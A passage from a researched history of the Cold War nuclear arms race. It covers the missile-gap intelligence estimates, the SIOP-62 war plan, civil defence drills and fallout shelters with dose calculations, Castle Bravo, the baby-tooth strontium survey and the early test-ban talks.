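In the 1950s the Soviet Union barred foreigners from most of its territory, and Western intelligence services had no spies with access to its missile programme. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* brings together two detailed accounts of how American analysts tried to make up for the missing information. One is a formerly secret history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter of the CIA, the other a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

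The first scare, over bombers, began in July 1955, when American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new long-range Bison bombers overhead. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that production would speed up, and in 1956 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers in four or five years. A CIA team under the economist Edward Proctor then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Some analysts later suspected that the pilots at the air show had circled and flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed this.

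The bomber forecast proved wrong just as the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind this figure. Air Force analysts had believed that the Soviet Union wanted 500 bombers to attack American targets, and when the bombers failed to appear, they applied the same number to ICBMs. The United States expected to have only 65 ICBMs ready by 1961, and critics of President Eisenhower began to warn of a "missile gap".

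The forecasts shrank over the next four years, but not nearly fast enough. Parkinson and Potter give the estimates, along with the number of launchers that the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Most agencies, June 1961 | Air Force, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
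| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

The analysts could detect Soviet missile tests by radar. Their basic mistake, a reasonable one, was to assume that a country that kept testing a missile meant to deploy it widely. The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon because it needed enormous launch facilities and a supercold propellant that crews could not leave in it for long, so Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for better models.

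By 1959 there were signs that the Soviet missile force was smaller than American estimates assumed. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by that summer, but there had been only 25. The panel concluded that there was no crash programme, but still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a force of that size might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any trace of them. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range.

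The Air Force replied that the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked. To prove that there was no big missile force, the CIA would have needed pictures of every place that could hold one, and its U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because Moscow protested and because he hoped for arms control talks. He let them resume, and on 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several of the suspected sites. That ended the flights over Soviet territory.

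Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to sustain the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim.

Some Americans had reasons to believe him. A large Soviet missile force was a good argument for a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was hiding the true number of Soviet tests. Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, took Lanphier to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. In January 1960 Dulles had to defend a lower estimate at a hostile Senate hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, another Democrat who hoped to become president. John F. Kennedy also campaigned on the missile gap and won the election that November.

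But self-interest explains the spread of the estimates better than it explains their error. The Air Force usually gave the highest figures and the Army and Navy the lowest, which fits their budget interests. In June 1961 the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only "a few" ICBMs. They were right, but their budgets gave them reason to say so whether or not it was true. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Kaplan's explanation is that even the CIA's sceptics assumed Soviet leaders wanted a force able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Each new piece of evidence changed their view of which weapon the Soviet Union would use, but not their belief that it wanted such a force.

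Photographs from space settled the matter. Corona, a secret CIA satellite programme, failed thirteen times before a satellite returned usable film of the Soviet Union in August 1960. That mission provided more coverage than all 24 U-2 flights over the country combined. (Governments later used satellites of this kind to verify arms treaties.) As more film came back, many suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or barely under construction. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually build many missiles.

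On 21 September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, which was probably still several times too high. The United States had been ahead in ICBMs all year, and probably since 1959.

### A war plan for every target at once

While the CIA was searching for Soviet missiles, American officers were writing the country's first comprehensive plan for nuclear war. The Air Force, Navy and Army had each acquired nuclear weapons in the 1950s and often aimed them at the same targets. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single target list and a single plan. The Navy objected strongly because the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, would be in charge of writing the plan. After a year of argument, Eisenhower sided with Twining.

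The result was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect on 1 April 1961. Under the plan, the United States could strike first with its full nuclear force if it was convinced that a Soviet attack was coming. If the Soviet Union struck first, the United States would retaliate with its alert force, the bombers and missiles ready to launch at short notice. The National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, has published many of the documents behind the plan.

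| | Alert force | Full force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | 1,706 | 3,240 |
| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Total yield | 2,164 megatons | 7,847 megatons |
| Estimated deaths | 175 million | 285 million |

The full attack would have had roughly half a million times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Its targets were in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, and included about 150 urban and industrial areas. The figures for yields and deaths come from notes that Kaplan took from Navy files in 1981, before the Navy closed them again. The death figures cover only Russians and Chinese, and are probably too low, because the planners treated blast as the main source of damage and largely ignored the fires that would follow.

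Much of the plan's enormous size came from the levels of certainty that it demanded. For more than 200 targets, the planners wanted at least a 95% chance that a weapon would arrive. They gave a typical bomber or missile about a 74.5% chance of getting through. If the chances are independent, two weapons give

1 − (0.255 × 0.255) = 93.5%

which falls just short, so the target needs a third. But there is then a 41% chance that all three weapons arrive at a place that needed only one. York, by then head of research at the Pentagon, told the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, how sensitive the total was to such choices. Reducing the required chance of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the number of weapons, and raising it to 99% would double it. The last few points of certainty are expensive because it takes as many weapons to cut a target's chance of survival from 10% to 1% as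 it does to cut it from 100% to 10%.

The planners also set a very high standard for what counted as destruction. When McNamara asked in February 1961 how many weapons they would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, they said three, of 80 kilotons each. The bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki yielded 22 kilotons. They counted a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, observed that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese."

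The planners assumed that every bomb would explode at ground level, which throws up far more fallout than an explosion in the air. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, warned that the weapons could be "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy." General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not in the war. General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of that, because "it would really screw up the plan." Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it wasn't their war was not a good plan.

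When SIOP-62 came into force, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. It also had bombers, and shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe. But American planners did not know where the ICBMs were, and in late 1960 they could not assign any weapons to them. Burke concluded that a pre-emptive strike would not save the United States from serious damage.

### Why presidents could not change it

Eisenhower had worried about nuclear overkill for years. After a November 1958 briefing on a war in which the United States hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he said there was a limit to the devastation people could endure and asked for a study of smaller alternatives. The study recommended attacking military and urban targets together. His science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, privately found the scale of killing "appalling". Eisenhower was troubled too, but he approved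 the recommendation in February 1960, and in August he insisted that the opening attack be simultaneous and fully integrated.

In November Kistiakowsky visited the planners and reported back on their plan. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the number of targets and the overkill had frightened "the devil out of" him. He now wanted to "get this thing right down to the deterrence" and sent Kistiakowsky's criticisms to the Pentagon, but he had about two months left in office.

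Eisenhower had been a five-star general and was not in awe of other generals. A president could set the plan's aims, but the officers who turned those aims into weapons and flight paths made the choices that determined its size. Few outsiders could check their work because the plan had its own category of secrecy. Kistiakowsky got access only because a letter from Eisenhower gave him nearly the authority of a secretary of defense. The Strategic Air Command had won the planning job partly by pointing to its advanced computers, but a Navy investigation later found that the command used them for less than 5% of the targeting.

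The plan was also hard to trim because its parts depended on one another. The first weapons would destroy air defences to open corridors for later bombers, so if a president spared one country, bombers crossing it might not get through. The planners argued that leaving out any category of target would weaken the whole attack. A president who disliked the plan had no smaller one to use instead, and could not write one during a crisis.

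Kennedy and McNamara pressed for more choices. The next version of the war plan allowed a president to hold back some attacks or to strike only military targets, but each option was still so large that one insider called them "five choices for massive retaliation." The plan kept this basic structure until the late 1970s, when presidents obtained more limited options.

### What drove the race

The simplest explanation of an arms race is that each side reacts to the other, and this fits the timing of American decisions well. The hydrogen bomb had low priority until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and the United States started or sped up about a dozen weapons programmes after Sputnik. Reaction is a much weaker explanation for the size of the American build-up. American officials in 1960 were reacting to a Soviet force that existed mainly in their own forecasts, and the build-up continued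 after those forecasts fell sharply. The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman ICBMs in the 1960s.

Missiles take years to build, so a government has to prepare for what its rival may have by the time its own are ready. Penkovskiy's warning was correct, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. That makes the American build-up easier to defend, but it also makes reaction to Soviet forces a weaker explanation for it, because a gloomy enough forecast can justify a force of almost any size.

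Domestic and bureaucratic pressure better explains the size of the American arsenal. The planners' own criteria, rather than anything the Soviet Union did, required three 80-kiloton bombs for a city like Nagasaki. The long target list then became an argument for buying more weapons, as Eisenhower came to see. Such pressure also helped turn weak evidence of Soviet missiles into a national alarm. It mattered less in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon and the Joint Chiefs pushed hard for the bomb, but Truman could have used strong opposition within his own government as cover for refusing. He seems to have been moved mainly by the fear that the Soviet Union would build it first.

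A third explanation is that the technology had a momentum of its own. American physicists had scheduled their first boosting experiment before the Soviet atomic test, and Sakharov was designing a fusion bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. Scientists in both countries were following similar ideas, and research on the Super had no natural stopping point short of a working bomb. But governments could still turn down the options that technical progress gave them. The Soviet Union had the world's first ICBM and chose to deploy hardly any.

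The three causes reinforced one another, and the other two seem to have depended most on rivalry. The Air Force could not have won support for a large missile force without an enemy who might plausibly have one too. Khrushchev, who wanted the Soviet Union to look stronger than it was, made that threat plausible by boasting of missiles he had not built. His boasts helped persuade the United States to build a real lead in missiles.

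## Civil defence: school drills, city exercises and fallout shelters

While American officers were assigning bombs to Soviet cities, other officials were teaching Americans how to survive an attack on American cities. Civil defence means measures to protect the population from attack, such as drills, shelters and evacuation. The American programme is now best remembered, usually as a joke, for children crouching under school desks. Some of the advice was physically sound, but it helped people in the middle of a large city much less than people farther out.

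### A turtle and a siren

The Federal Civil Defense Administration paid for the nine-minute film *Duck and Cover*, which came out in January 1952. A cartoon turtle named Bert pulls into his shell when a monkey dangles a firecracker over him. Real children then show what to do at the flash of an atomic bomb, such as diving under their desks, and a family at a picnic hides under the blanket. Public schools in New York helped make the film, according to the Library of Congress catalogue. Millions of pupils saw it, and many practised the movements in class. Psychologists rarely surveyed children's nuclear fears before the 1960s, so it is hard to say how much this frightened them.

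From 1954, adults had their own drill, Operation Alert, which scores of cities held on the same day each year. People in the target areas had to take cover for fifteen minutes while federal officials practised leaving Washington, and President Eisenhower moved to a tent city outside the capital. According to PBS's *Operation Alert*, the next day's newspapers reported how many imaginary bombs had fallen and how many people they would have killed. The first exercise went smoothly. CONELRAD (2010), a website on Cold War culture, quotes a New York Times report that New Yorkers went "loyally to the shelters" but "didn't really understand what was happening."

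In 1955 New York State made refusing to take cover during a drill a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. The drill on 15 June simulated an attack that caused 15 million casualties. Dorothy Day, co-founder of the Catholic Worker movement, and more than two dozen other pacifists stayed on the benches in City Hall Park. They told reporters that the government was only pretending it could protect people from a full-scale nuclear attack. Police arrested them, and a judge called them "murderers", according to *Price of Non-Conformity* (1955), a newspaper editorial that defended them. Day received a suspended sentence but kept protesting at later drills, and she spent a month in jail after the one in 1957, according to Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* (2009).

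Pacifists in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia also refused to take shelter in 1955, but officials there ignored them. New York penalised refusal, so its small protest led to arrests and publicity. In 1960 a group of young mothers took over much of the organising there and asked people to bring their children and wear their best clothes. About 1,000 people came, according to Pace University's *Anti Civil Defense Drill Protests*, and police arrested only 26. Between 2,000 and 2,500 came in 1961, and the government cancelled the exercise in 1962. The protests probably helped to end it, but the government was also shifting its attention from drills to fallout shelters.

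### What Congress would pay for

In its first budget request, in 1951, the civil defence agency asked for $403 million, most of it for shelters. Congress granted less than a twelfth of that. Blanchard (1986) blames the agency as well as Congress in *American Civil Defense 1945–1984*, a history published by the agency's eventual successor. The agency's first director had given an offhand estimate of $300 billion for a complete system, and officials could not explain what the $250 million they wanted for shelters would buy or how many lives it would save. They asked for the same amount for shelters in each of the next two years.

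| Request | Asked | Granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1951, first budget | $403 million | $31.75 million |
| 1961, during the Berlin crisis | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
| 1962 | $695 million | about half the previous year's sum |
| 1963 | $346.9 million | $87.8 million |

Many members of Congress thought civil defence was a job for states, towns and families. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled its funding, thought stockpiling medicine was a waste because corner drugstores were "everywhere". Fear of war made more money available for a few months at a time. President Kennedy complained in July 1962 that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested" (Realtime1960s, *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*).

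### The shelter boom

In May 1961 Kennedy told Congress that only the power to retaliate, not civil defence, could deter an attack. But deterrence assumes rational leaders, so he wanted shelters as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident.

Two months later the Soviet Union was threatening to end Western rights in West Berlin. In a televised speech, *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, Kennedy (1961) said that families beyond the reach of blast and fire "can still be saved" if they had warning and a shelter. Most of the money he requested was for finding, marking and stocking space in existing buildings. But he also promised to let every citizen know what steps to take "without delay", and many people took this as advice to build a shelter at home.

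Businesses rushed to sell fallout shelters. The number of government-approved shelter dealers rose from 51 to 351 between July and December 1961, according to *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the trade, and many more firms operated without approval. A swimming pool company in Las Vegas turned one of its designs upside down and called it a shelter. A customer in Philadelphia had half built a shelter before noticing it had no ventilation. Prices ranged from $150 to tens of thousands of dollars.

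Fallout shelters attracted many onlookers but few buyers. James Cline's display in Royal Oak, Michigan, drew more than 2,000 visitors in eight weeks but led to only one sale. It also drew accusations of profiteering and warmongering. James Byrne, a plywood salesman in Detroit, ordered steel kits that two men could supposedly assemble in two to four hours. His workmen took ten hours, then had to pour several cubic yards of sand into the walls through a gap of a few inches. Byrne's door-to-door team sold none. He tried again in car parks during the Cuban missile crisis, and finally gave his display model away. About 600 shelter companies went bankrupt within two years.

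The promised booklet, *Fallout Protection*, came out at the end of 1961. An early draft relied heavily on private shelters, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained to Kennedy that it would save Republicans and sacrifice Democrats, since poorer people in city flats had nowhere to build one. The final version gave more weight to shared public shelters. The government dropped a plan to post a copy to every home and instead printed 25 million for people to collect.

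Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues (1964), in *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs*, asked 1,434 Americans in mid-1963 whether they had set up a fallout shelter, and 31 of them (2.2%) said yes. With so few, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 1.5% to 3%. A share of 2.2% implies about a million shelters, but Consumer Reports counted only 200,000 kits sold in 1961 and 1962. Some owners built their own shelters, and others may have used the word loosely. An often repeated figure of 1.4%, which Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* applies to the whole country, seems to come from a survey of eight large cities.

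Cost was one obstacle. In that survey, 67% of people said shelters cost more than most families could afford, and 75% would have accepted a free one. The public also overestimated how much the government spent on civil defence. The median guess in 1963 was $4.64 per person a year, but the actual figure was well under a dollar. Almost half of those asked wanted the government to spend more than they thought it did. By November 1963, government surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces in existing buildings, but only 14 million had been stocked, enough for about 7% of Americans.

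### To save lives or to steady nerves?

Oakes's *The Imaginary War* argues that officials in the 1950s knew they could not protect Americans from a real nuclear attack, and that they used civil defence to manage emotion. A threat to fight a nuclear war over Europe is believable only if voters will accept the risk, and terrified voters might demand that their government back down. Drills and films presented nuclear war as something a well-prepared family could survive. Oakes's later essay, *Mobilizing for World War III*, says that planners considered civil defence an "indispensable element of the domestic underpinning of nuclear deterrence."

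Blanchard, who worked for the federal emergency agency, argues that civil defence could have worked and that its problems were political. He reports that every government study from 1945 to 1974 found that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives.

The budgets fit both accounts. Most of what Americans got in the 1950s was films and drills, which are cheap and are what a government would choose if it mainly wanted to calm people. But the agency also kept asking for shelters, and Congress repeatedly refused. Civil defence was also not very good at calming people. The rush of 1961 disturbed Kennedy so much that he stopped giving speeches on the subject. Oakes's account explains why presidents put up with a programme they would not pay for, but it does not settle whether the advice was any good.

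### Whom ducking helps

The flash of a nuclear explosion arrives at once, and the blast follows at roughly the speed of sound. People who go to the window to see what happened may be standing there when the glass breaks. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, a teacher who saw the flash told 44 children to get under their desks. She stayed standing and was badly cut by flying glass, but none of the children were hurt.

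Most houses collapse within about 1.7 kilometres of a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, and a desk gives little protection there. Windows break as far as about 4.6 kilometres away, where the blast arrives about twelve seconds after the flash. The ring between those distances has about six times the area of the circle inside it. Ducking is therefore useful over most of the damaged area, although fewer people may live in the ring than in the centre.

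A one-megaton bomb multiplies both distances by about four. Houses collapse up to 7 kilometres away, over an area more than twice the size of Manhattan, and windows break up to almost 19 kilometres away. The ring between those distances is still six times larger than the circle inside it, but the circle now covers most of a city and the ring lies largely in the suburbs. Ducking can protect people more from the heat of the larger bomb, because its fireball radiates for several seconds and someone who covers up quickly avoids part of the burn.

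Recent modelling supports getting away from windows, but suggests that being indoors is not enough. In *Nuclear explosion impact on humans indoors* (2023), Ioannis Kokkinakis and Dimitris Drikakis simulated how the blast from a 750-kiloton warhead would move through a concrete building that stays standing. Air rushing through doors and corridors could throw people against the walls. The safest places were the corners of a room away from any opening.

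### How long to stay inside

Fallout is radioactive debris that descends after a nuclear explosion. The finest particles can travel around the world, as they did after weapons tests, but the deadliest fallout lands downwind within hours. Under the seven-ten rule, the dose rate falls to about a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. An outdoor rate of 10 sieverts an hour one hour after the explosion would fall to about 1 after seven hours, 0.1 after two days and 0.01 after two weeks. A dose of around 4 sieverts over a short period kills about half of people who go untreated.

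The rule approximates a formula in which the rate after *t* hours is the rate at one hour multiplied by *t*<sup>−1.2</sup>. The total dose from the first hour to the end of the second week is about 3.4 times the one-hour rate, and nearly 80% of it arrives in the first two days. The table shows the two-week dose in a badly contaminated place and a less contaminated one, using typical values for how much radiation each kind of building lets in.

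| Where people stay | Radiation let in | Dose if the rate starts at 10 sieverts an hour | Dose if it starts at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoors | all | 34 sieverts | 6.9 sieverts |
| Wooden house | a third | 11 | 2.3 |
| Basement | a tenth | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Good fallout shelter | a fortieth | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In the less contaminated place, going indoors is enough to save most people. In the more contaminated place, sheltering in a wooden house is fatal and a basement gives roughly even odds of survival, but a good shelter prevents almost all the deaths. Timing matters just as much. An hour's walk through the worst fallout gives a dose of about 6.5 sieverts one hour after the explosion, but only about 0.1 sieverts two days later.

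The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* quotes the journalist Hanson Baldwin, who warned in 1962 that survivors might come out into a contaminated area and receive a lethal dose while walking to safety. On these figures, a full day's walk after two weeks would add only about 0.2 sieverts. But Baldwin's warning holds if more bombs have gone off in the meantime, or if people run out of water on the third day and have to leave.

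Michael Dillon of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated in 2014 when people should move from a poor shelter to a better one. If the better shelter is about five minutes away, they should go at once. If it is 15 minutes away, they should take cover nearby first, but set off within 30 minutes of the explosion. Dillon's colleague Brooke Buddemeier modelled a small bomb exploding at ground level in Los Angeles, and estimated that fallout would cause 285,000 casualties if nobody more than a mile away took shelter, and 45,000 if everyone used a shallow basement. Both studies assume a single small bomb and a functioning country outside the city that can send help, so their results are much less applicable to a war with hundreds of large warheads.

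### Bigger bombs and faster missiles

American civil defence advice changed as the weapons did. After the first hydrogen bomb tests, the civil defence director, Val Peterson, concluded that cities were doomed and that people would have to leave them. Then the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 showed that fallout could kill across thousands of square miles, so people who left might be caught in the open. One plan had them digging trenches beside the highways and covering them with tarpaper. ICBMs soon left too little time to evacuate a city after a warning, so people would have to leave days before an attack. In 1957 the civil defence agency listed *Duck and Cover* as "obsolete" in a report reproduced by the Library of Congress (2015).

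Fallout shelters were the defence least affected by these changes, because people downwind would still have time to reach one after an explosion without warning. In 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel advising Eisenhower, recommended spending $25 billion on them and estimated that they would prevent nearly half the casualties in a nuclear war. Eisenhower refused, partly because of the cost and partly because he was trying to ease tensions with Moscow.

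As protection, the programme was sensible for small towns, farms and outer suburbs, but close to useless in the centre of a city hit by a hydrogen bomb. Officials blurred that difference by telling everyone to prepare in much the same way. To that extent, Oakes is right that the public saw a more manageable war than planners expected.

### Could shelters provoke an attack?

Protecting civilians can also look threatening. The last of Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a retaliatory force was the enemy's shelters and evacuation, so a country that protects its people very well weakens its rival's ability to deter it. The rival may suspect that the country is preparing to strike first and shelter from the response. One customer shouted at a shelter salesman in Michigan that more shelters made it more likely that someone would start a war. By the 1980s many American policymakers regarded civil defence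 as close to heresy for a similar reason, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), which argued for more of it.

The usual reply is that no affordable shelter programme could make nuclear war worth starting, because if a war would kill 100 million people and shelters saved half of them, 50 million would still die. This argument is convincing when the other side has a secure second-strike capability, but weaker when a first strike could destroy most of its missiles, because evacuating a few cities might then reduce expected deaths to a number a frightened leader would accept. A sudden evacuation during a crisis is also far more alarming than shelters built slowly over decades.

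The Soviet civil defence programme included compulsory training, plans to evacuate cities, and blast shelters for officials and essential workers. Blanchard reports a CIA estimate that a programme of that size would cost the United States roughly $3 billion a year, at a time when the country was spending about $170 million. Some Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. But *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), a CIA study, found that an attack after only a few hours' preparation would cause well over 100 million Soviet casualties. The CIA did not expect the programme to make Soviet leaders more willing to risk war.

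### Doors in Britain, bunkers in Switzerland

The British government planned to release its advice only when war seemed close, but after the press took an interest, it put the booklet *Protect and Survive* on sale in 1980. The booklet told householders to choose a room far from the outside walls, lean doors against an inner wall, pile bags of earth on top, and stay in the house for two weeks. The physics was reasonable for people threatened only by fallout. But Britain is small and had many targets, so large numbers of people would have been too close to an explosion for fallout to be their only danger. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and the government's booklet ended up helping the disarmament movement.

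Switzerland built shelters instead of asking people to improvise them. Since the 1960s its laws have required owners of new homes to include a shelter or pay towards a public one, and the country now has about 9 million places, roughly one for each resident. The cost was bearable because it was spread over sixty years. Nobody could mistake the shelters for preparation to strike first, since Switzerland had no nuclear weapons. But shelters are harder to run than to build. In a 1987 exercise at Lucerne's Sonnenberg tunnel, which was supposed to hold 20,000 people, one of the blast doors would not close properly.

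### The return of the booklets

Most of Europe let civil defence lapse after 1991 and began to rebuild it after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2024 Sweden started sending every household a new edition of *If Crisis or War Comes*. It advises people to take cover in a nuclear attack as they would in an air raid, and says that radiation drops sharply after a couple of days. In March 2025 the European Commission, with floods and power cuts in mind as well as war, urged governments to help households prepare to manage alone for at least 72 hours. After 72 hours, the dose rate from fallout would be below 1% of its level one hour after the explosion. France published a national preparedness guide in November 2025, and Poland sent printed guides to households that winter.

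Booklets are much quicker to produce than shelters. Germany has about 580 public shelters left, with room for around 0.5% of its people, and many need repair. In June 2025 the head of its civil protection office proposed quickly adapting tunnels, underground stations and car parks to shelter a million people. In January 2025 Norway's government proposed bringing back a rule, dropped in 1998, that large new buildings must have shelters. Finland never stopped building shelters and has room in them for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people.

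## Fallout from testing and the treaty of 1963

Nuclear weapons tests spread fallout around the world, though in smaller amounts than a nuclear war would have. Fear of this fallout helped to produce the first treaty restricting how the nuclear powers developed their weapons. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground.

### Castle Bravo

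On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory that it governed for the United Nations. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the extra energy came from the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium when the designers had expected only one to contribute much.

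*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), attributes the contamination more to the device's location than to the unexpected yield that many accounts blame. The device stood on a coral reef so that scientists could connect their instruments, and the fireball sucked up pulverised coral, which fell back quickly as radioactive ash. The inhabited islands would probably have received fallout even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test that spring also produced an enormous cloud. The designers had also calculated that 15 megatons was possible, and they told the test's scientific leaders so eleven days beforehand. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, but this conclusion doesn't favour the laboratory, because it means the planners could have foreseen the contamination.

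Ash fell like snow on Rongelap, about 110 miles from the test site, and children played in it (Pierce, 2024, *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*). American ships and aircraft took two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap and Utirik. In April the islanders asked the United Nations to stop the tests, or at least to make sure that the Americans took precautions. American officials replied that they had "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects", but a year later they still thought Rongelap too dangerous for its people to go home. In the 1990s Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues examined 3,709 Marshallese born before the test and diagnosed 30 thyroid cancers (2007, *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*). Screening also finds small cancers that would never have caused symptoms, so that count alone does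 not show how many were due to fallout.

The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. They were 14 miles outside the zone that the US Navy had closed to shipping, mainly to keep spies away rather than to protect ships from radiation. They reached port two weeks later with radiation sickness, and the test became world news. American specialists offered to help treat them but, for security reasons, would not tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The United States sent his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million.

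Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said the boat had been inside the closed zone and blamed a shift in the wind for the fallout on the islands. Air Force weather officers privately complained that their forecast had been nearly right. In May the commission's own doctors warned that it was unwise to assume all the fishermen would recover, and officials asked Congress to keep the warning quiet. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that a Pentagon study that month found a bomb like Bravo could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels "hazardous to human life". The commission continued to deny publicly that testing harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90 in food.

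### From pasture to teeth

Strontium-90 is a product of fission that loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Large explosions carry it into the upper atmosphere, and over months and years it falls, mostly in rain, on pasture far from the test site. Cows eat the grass and pass some of the strontium into their milk. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, a growing child's body builds it into bones and teeth, where its radiation can cause bone cancer or leukaemia.

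In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring radioactive fallout in baby teeth, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. A citizens' group in St Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began collecting teeth under the direction of the physician Louise Reiss. It received almost 15,000 in the first year and nearly 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library of Washington University, whose dental school analysed them.

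The researchers needed to know which tooth they had and when the child was born. About 32% of an incisor's crown forms before birth and 68% after, while a second molar's crown forms almost entirely after birth, according to a paper by Rosenthal, one of the dental scientists. They could therefore treat the level in an incisor as

0.32 × level before birth + 0.68 × level after birth

and compare it with the strontium in the diet of the mother and then the child. Levels rose and fell with the tests. The Becker Medical Library gives a hundredfold rise for children born between 1945 and 1965, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* a fiftyfold rise between births in 1950 and 1963. The later starting point, after testing had begun, probably explains much of the difference.

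Neither figure can have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. When Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey to the Senate in 1963, he had results from children born in the 1950s, before the heaviest fallout. Those results were still powerful evidence, because parents could see that fallout from the tests was reaching their own children. But the survey measured only exposure. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, points out that it never followed up the children's health.

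In St Louis in May 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling drafted a petition against testing with help from Barry Commoner, who later helped found the tooth survey's committee. By January 1958 more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries had signed it, and Pauling delivered it to the United Nations.

Edward Teller told President Eisenhower that further tests would lead to "clean" bombs, which would get nearly all their energy from fusion and so produce little fallout. But the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out in December 1957 that fusion releases neutrons that turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14, which lasts for thousands of years. Andrei Sakharov, who was still designing Soviet hydrogen bombs, calculated in 1958 that the carbon-14 from 50 megatons of tests would seriously harm about 330,000 people (von Hippel, 2022, *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear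 Weapon Test Explosions*).

### The pause in testing

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests that autumn before negotiations opened.

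Underground tests soon became the main obstacle to a test ban, because their tremors resemble small earthquakes. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that new data showed the two were much harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegates rightly disputed the numbers. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the error did not become known for several years.

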